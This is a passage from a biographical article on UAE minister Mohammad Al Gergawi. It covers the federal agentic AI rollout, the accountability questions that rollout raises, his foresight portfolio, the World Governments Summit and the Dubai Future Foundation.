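The government has at least begun to define which systems qualify. Gulf News reporter Ali Al Hammadi writes in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* that federal bodies will assess their own systems against technical and operational criteria. Common criteria should make the count more consistent, but officials whose careers depend on fast adoption have a reason to interpret them generously. The final percentage will be more reliable if someone outside these bodies checks it.

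In May, Al Gergawi said his ministry had about 140 agentic assistants, which is the clearest figure for AI already in use. The project had begun less than a month earlier, so many of the assistants probably predate it. The figure also does not measure how much work the assistants do or how well they do it.

By September the project had finished its first phase of building skills, surveying the government's services and tasks, and setting priorities. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reported that ministries had submitted projects to launch in the next phase. The government was setting up FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies could build and run their agents.

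In October the council discussed the results of connecting ministries to FedAI, along with staff training and a plan to launch AI assistants, according to Al Bayan's *منصور بن زايد يترأس المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية* (2026). It reviewed the government's AI work again in November. On 27 November The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported that outside partners were joining the project.

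By early December 2026, more than seven months into its two years, the project had a structure, a platform and a list of work to convert, but no published measure of progress towards the 50%. The council's updates from September to November did not include the share of services or operations converted, or the number of employees trained. Al Gergawi had said in May that he was confident of exceeding the target, but this was still a forecast. A careful project might well spend its first months on preparation, so the lack of figures is not necessarily a bad sign.

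### People and autonomous decisions

Al Gergawi presents the project as good for employees. In May he said that AI frees people instead of replacing them, and gives them more time for family, business and creative work. In June he said that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable". The April announcement emphasized autonomy more. Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models could run a series of actions "without human intervention", and described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

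The two descriptions can both be true, because Al Gergawi was talking mainly about jobs and Sheikh Mohammed about tasks. The government could keep all 80,000 employees and still let software make decisions they used to make. Even on jobs, Al Gergawi's assurance is incomplete. The announcement promises training for all federal employees and says people come first, but it also lists lower operating costs as a benefit and does not guarantee anyone's job. If the workforce became ten times as productive, the government would have to find far more work for its employees or would need fewer of them.

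Al Gergawi's assurance also does not cover the people who use government services. If an AI agent wrongly refused someone a permit, the applicant would want to know who was responsible, whether an official would review the case and how to appeal.

There has been little independent scrutiny of these questions. *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classed the plan as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm but had not done so. It listed accountability and human autonomy as the principles at stake, and mismanagement, violations of rights and disruption as possible harms. These concerns are reasonable, but the assessment is not an expert review. An AI system wrote it from news reports, and the OECD says that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

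The official safeguards deal mainly with security and data. Federal bodies will access AI models through a single secure gateway, and can use either commercial models or open-source ones hosted on infrastructure under national control. In April the cabinet also approved a policy on sharing data between government bodies, which includes rules on privacy and security. It approved a guide that encourages feasibility studies and pilots for digital projects as well. The rollout is to proceed in phases, with continuous performance assessment.

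These measures could prevent leaks, bad records and some badly designed systems, but they do not establish who must approve an AI agent's decision or how someone can challenge it. A minister's constitutional responsibility to the president and the rulers does little to help an applicant whose permit was wrongly refused. Existing complaint procedures may still apply, but the announcements do not explain how they would work when an agent has made the decision.

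### Standing in 2026

Al Gergawi received two state honours in 2026, the Order of the Union in February and the Mohammed bin Rashid Scarf in October. His standing extends beyond Dubai; in 2017 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed of Abu Dhabi, now the UAE's president, named him Federal Personality of the Year. These honours are good evidence that the country's leaders value him, but weaker evidence of how well his projects have worked.

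On 9 November 2026, Al Gergawi spoke at the opening of the Government Annual Meetings in Abu Dhabi, which Sheikh Mohammed chaired. He said that the UAE would move forward 20 years for every year it was set back. The National's *UAE will move forward 20 years* (2026) called the message defiant. He also said that projects worth AED 4 trillion (about $1.1 trillion) were under way, according to Emarat Al Youm's *محمد القرقاوي* (2026), and credited the country's leaders with wisdom and quick decisions. He described the meetings as a time for the government to review its work and reset its priorities.

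## "The Future" portfolio, the World Governments Summit and the Dubai Future Foundation

Al Gergawi has held three jobs concerned with the future. He was the federal minister responsible for foresight from February 2016 to July 2020. He also chairs the World Governments Summit, which began in 2013, and is managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, which dates from 2016. The three are easy to confuse because they share officials, themes and even exhibits, but only the foresight portfolio was a federal office.

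### Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future

Al Gergawi's title became Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future in February 2016, when foresight was added to his portfolio. According to his UAE Cabinet biography, his task was to develop a Future Foresight Strategy that would prepare the government for change. Unlike forecasting, foresight involves working through several possible futures, for example for hospitals or water supply, and looking for policies that would work in most of them.

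The strategy aimed to make this a routine part of government planning. According to the UAE Government's summary, the government would produce studies and scenarios for every priority sector and base its plans and policies on them. The strategy also called for foresight training, research reports on each sector, and models of the future of health, education, development and the environment.

Its best-documented work was on another of its aims, international partnerships. The government signed a hosting agreement with the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, and on 13 November 2016 Al Gergawi opened the first annual meeting of the Global Future Councils in Dubai. The councils are panels of experts, each assigned a topic. He told them that rapid technological change and threats such as global warming and water stress meant countries had to focus on the future, according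 to the World Economic Forum's *UAE Minister Gergawi* (2016). A year later he declared the UAE an "open global laboratory" for new technologies, according to the Forum's *UAE to Become Open Global Laboratory to Fashion the Future* (2017). In 2018 he joined the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation.

The official summary of the strategy lists aims but not results, so it doesn't show whether a ministry changed a plan because of a scenario. That would be a harder test of the strategy than whether meetings and panels took place, which is easy to document.

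In his opening speech at the 2019 summit, Al Gergawi said that governments "in their old form" could no longer shape the future, because private companies were investing more and more in research. Arab News' *UAE's Minister of Future* (2019) quotes him as saying that whoever owned ideas and imagination would own the future.

He explained his remedy most fully after the portfolio had ended, in an interview published through the Forum, *Governments must be futurists, says Mohammad Al Gergawi* (Schwab, Malleret and Al Gergawi, 2022). He said that governments should plan 20 to 50 years ahead instead of four or five, and that "every ministry needs to have a futurist". He wanted younger officials and faster work. The Prime Minister's Office had set up an accelerator, a unit that gave people 24 to 48 hours to tackle certain problems, and Uzbekistan and Jordan had adopted the model.

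In the interview, Al Gergawi was asked whether democracies, with elections every few years, were badly suited to such planning. He declined to rank political systems and said principles mattered more, although his first principle was a long-term vision that did not follow the election cycle. His best example was Estonia, a democracy whose technology programme continued through changes of government. Estonia supports his view that more than one system can plan ahead. The UAE is a weaker test, because Sheikh Mohammed has been prime minister since 2006 and his plans have not had to survive a successor.

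### From Government Summit to World Governments Summit

The summit began in 2013 as the Government Summit, with sessions on citizens' trust, social media and the measurement of development. Around the start of 2016 it became the World Government Summit and gained a permanent organisation that works between the annual meetings. It adopted the plural "Governments" later, and still used the singular in 2022, when it launched a report at Davos on the main decisions facing government leaders. It wrote the report with a research institute of the consulting firm Kearney.

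As chairman, Al Gergawi gives the opening address, receives visiting leaders and writes forewords to reports. He also interviews guests, and the World Governments Summit lists his 2017 conversation with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, among his featured sessions. Al Roumi is the organisation's vice-chair, and Al Olama, the AI minister, has been its managing director. Ministers of the host government therefore run the summit, and most of its published statistics are official.

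Organisers expected more than 40 heads of state and government at the 2026 World Governments Summit, held from 3 to 5 February, according to *Rise of AI is redefining human capabilities, Mohammed Al Gergawi says* (Dennehy, 2026). Dubai Protocol (2026) put the number at more than 60 but included deputies, so the two figures may be compatible. Both sources give about 500 ministers and more than 150 governments.

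Middle East Online's *Leaders gather in Dubai as World Governments Summit shifts focus to AI* (2026) reported more than 6,250 participants, including 700 chief executives and 87 Nobel laureates, and called the summit the largest to date. That is doubtful if measured by total attendance, since the figure usually given for 2023 is 10,000. The official claim was only that the 2026 summit had more leaders than any before it.

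Attendance is also weak evidence of influence. The summit is useful to leaders as a place to announce their own policies. In 2026, for example, the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced there that Spain planned to bar children under 16 from social media.

### The opening addresses

Al Gergawi's addresses usually survey the state of the world and then ask governments to adapt. In 2024 he said that governments had imposed about 3,000 trade restrictions in 2022, nearly three times as many as in 2019, and urged them to see globalisation as a source of growth and human contact, Emirates 24/7 reported.

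In 2025 Al Gergawi reviewed the first quarter of the century, during which the world economy had grown from $34 trillion to $115 trillion and trade from $7 trillion to $33 trillion, according to the World Governments Summit's *Humanity is at pivotal moment 25 years into millennium* (2025). The National (2025) gave $33 trillion as the size of the world economy, apparently confusing it with trade.

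He set this growth against four failures and asked what would have happened if governments had chosen differently:

- Wars had killed more than two million people and displaced about 120 million, and only 4% of conflicts had led to peace agreements. What if governments had put diplomacy before force?
- Some 280 million people suffered from depression and mental illness, at a cost of $1 trillion a year. What if governments had cared about the quality of growth as well as its quantity?
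- Only 52% of people had confidence in their leaders. What if building trust had been a priority?
- About 630 million people still lived in poverty. What if human needs had led the global agenda?

Al Gergawi gave a cost only for the last question, estimating that ending hunger, providing universal education and improving health care would take about $800 billion a year, or roughly 0.7% of the world economy by his own figures. He concluded that the future required a commitment to human values, not miracles. His argument is more convincing for poverty than for war, where money is seldom the main obstacle.

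Al Gergawi's 2026 address was about how AI, advanced medicine, brain science and digital environments were changing people themselves. He compared these forces with farming, writing and law, and recalled that Socrates had feared writing would weaken memory. "After every revolution, there was a redefinition of government," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *'New kind of humanity'* (2026).

Al Gergawi argued that governments still approached citizens with outdated tools. Dennehy reported that he expected Generation Z to make up nearly 40% of the global workforce by 2040 and to want instant service, continuous learning and a balanced life. He said officials therefore had to replace bureaucracy with institutions designed around people. Gokulan's *AI won't just change jobs* summarised his view that it would be more dangerous for governments to fall behind humanity than to fall behind technology.

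Some of his predictions were much bolder than this argument needed. He said that global life expectancy had doubled in a century and could double again in the next. The average is now a little over 70, so doubling it again would take it above 140, well beyond the longest confirmed human life. Much of the first doubling came from fewer children dying, a gain that cannot be repeated on the same scale. But pensions and labour markets would need reform even if people lived only ten years longer.

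The address was also stronger on the need for change than on what to change. Euronews (2026) reported a general message from the opening sessions that incremental reform was no longer enough. Al Gergawi's 2022 interview is the better source for specific reforms.

### What he says about AI

AI has become more important in his speeches. In the 2022 interview, he expected it to become "a utility", a part of everyday life. By 2025, he was calling it an embryo that could come to rival human thought and creativity and "may even surpass them significantly".

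In February 2026, he called AI "a partner in the thinking process". He said it already helped doctors with diagnosis and could soon diagnose without them. He also expected AI's computing power to grow 800,000 to a million times in ten years, roughly quadrupling every year.

In October he asked, without giving an answer, whether AI was the last thing humans would invent. Al Bayan reported him as saying that if AI could design new tools and machines itself, people would have to redefine their role in innovation. That possibility is somewhat at odds with his assurance to federal employees in June that agentic AI makes people more capable, since a system that can invent on its own might not need their help.

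Al Gergawi's main concern is whether governments are ready for AI. *The World's AI Reckoning at the World Governments Summit* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine Business Today, drew a different question from the summit: what should humans allow machines to do? Al Gergawi has been more optimistic about that. In 2022 he said that the new tools both worried him and gave him hope, but that he believed "goodness will prevail".

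### Roles at the World Economic Forum

Al Gergawi co-chairs the Global Future Councils and sits on the World Economic Forum's Leadership Council, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed receives President, CEO of World Economic Forum* (2025). The Leadership Council supervises the Forum's long-term strategy. His government is the Forum's partner and host, so the Forum's accounts of him are not independent.

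The partnership predates his foresight portfolio. It began with the Global Agenda Councils, which Al Gergawi dates to 2008 and Aletihad's *UAE, World Economic Forum launch Annual Meeting of Global Future Leaders* (2026) dates to 2009. By his count, the two sets of councils have included more than 70 panels and 12,000 experts and leaders.

The Annual Meeting of Global Future Leaders first took place from 13 to 15 October 2026, with Al Gergawi as chairman. He told the opening session that people had asked eighteen years earlier how to prepare for the future, but now had to ask how to lead when the rules kept changing. He cited more than 60 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and military spending of nearly $3 trillion. Global public debt was close to 94% of economic output, which left many governments less able to invest in their people. He was more hopeful about energy because renewables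 had made up about 86% of the electricity capacity added worldwide in 2025. The first quality he asked of a leader was the ability to anticipate change.

At the Forum in October 2024, he told its founder, Klaus Schwab, that a lack of hope among the Middle East's young people was a major challenge and that creating hope mattered alongside technology and the economy, according to The National's *World Economic Forum in Dubai* (2024). He had made the same point in 2022, when he said the UAE named its Mars probe Hope to show young Arabs what people like them could do.

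He also wrote an article for the World Economic Forum, *Three choices for governments that will define our future*. It opens with the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail as the year 2000 began. His 2025 address also took 2000 as its starting point.

### The Dubai Future Foundation and the Museum of the Future

The Dubai Future Foundation grew out of the Dubai Museum of the Future Foundation. Al Gergawi led the new foundation's establishment in 2016, the same year he took on the federal foresight portfolio. He is its managing director and vice chairman of its board of trustees.

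His biography from the Dubai Future Foundation credits him with overseeing the launch of many foundation projects, including a centre for AI, a robotics programme and Dubai 10X, an initiative for the emirate's government departments. The list does not show how well the projects worked.

The foundation's Dubai Future Forum is an annual meeting of people who study the future. The first, in October 2022, brought together more than 400 futurists and other experts. Because of its name, the forum can be confused with the World Governments Summit and the World Economic Forum's meetings in Dubai.

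The forum meets at the Museum of the Future, which Al Gergawi chairs. Before the museum had a permanent building, it was an exhibition at the summit. In 2016 it took visitors on an imagined trip to 2035, and in 2017 it displayed an air taxi and 3D-printed food.

The museum's place among his institutions is still unclear. The foundation's biography of him lists the museum both among the foundation's projects and among those of the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Global Initiatives, a charitable group of which he is secretary general. He therefore holds a senior post in both organisations and also chairs the museum.

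### After July 2020

In July 2020 foresight was removed from Al Gergawi's portfolio and "the Future" was dropped from his title. Al Roumi is now Minister of State for Government Development and the Future, so she probably took over the federal work on foresight. It is less clear how the two ministers divided the duties in detail.

Al Gergawi kept much of the public side of the work. He wrote the foreword to a World Government Summit report on governments' priorities for 2021, one of which was to secure the long-term future. He also kept his posts at the foundation and continued to co-chair the Global Future Councils, the main international product of his time in the portfolio. When the councils met in October 2025, he spoke about readiness and international cooperation, while Al Roumi discussed how AI and data could help governments act early, according to the Dubai Media Office (2025).

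He probably kept some influence over federal foresight too. The strategy was meant to make foresight part of government planning, and he still oversees the federal government's overall strategy. Al Roumi, a minister of state, ranks below him and works under him at the summit and on the agentic AI project.

The change of title matters for dating sources. "Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future" is correct only from February 2016 to July 2020. Arab News called him "Minister of Future" in a 2019 headline, but that was never his full title.
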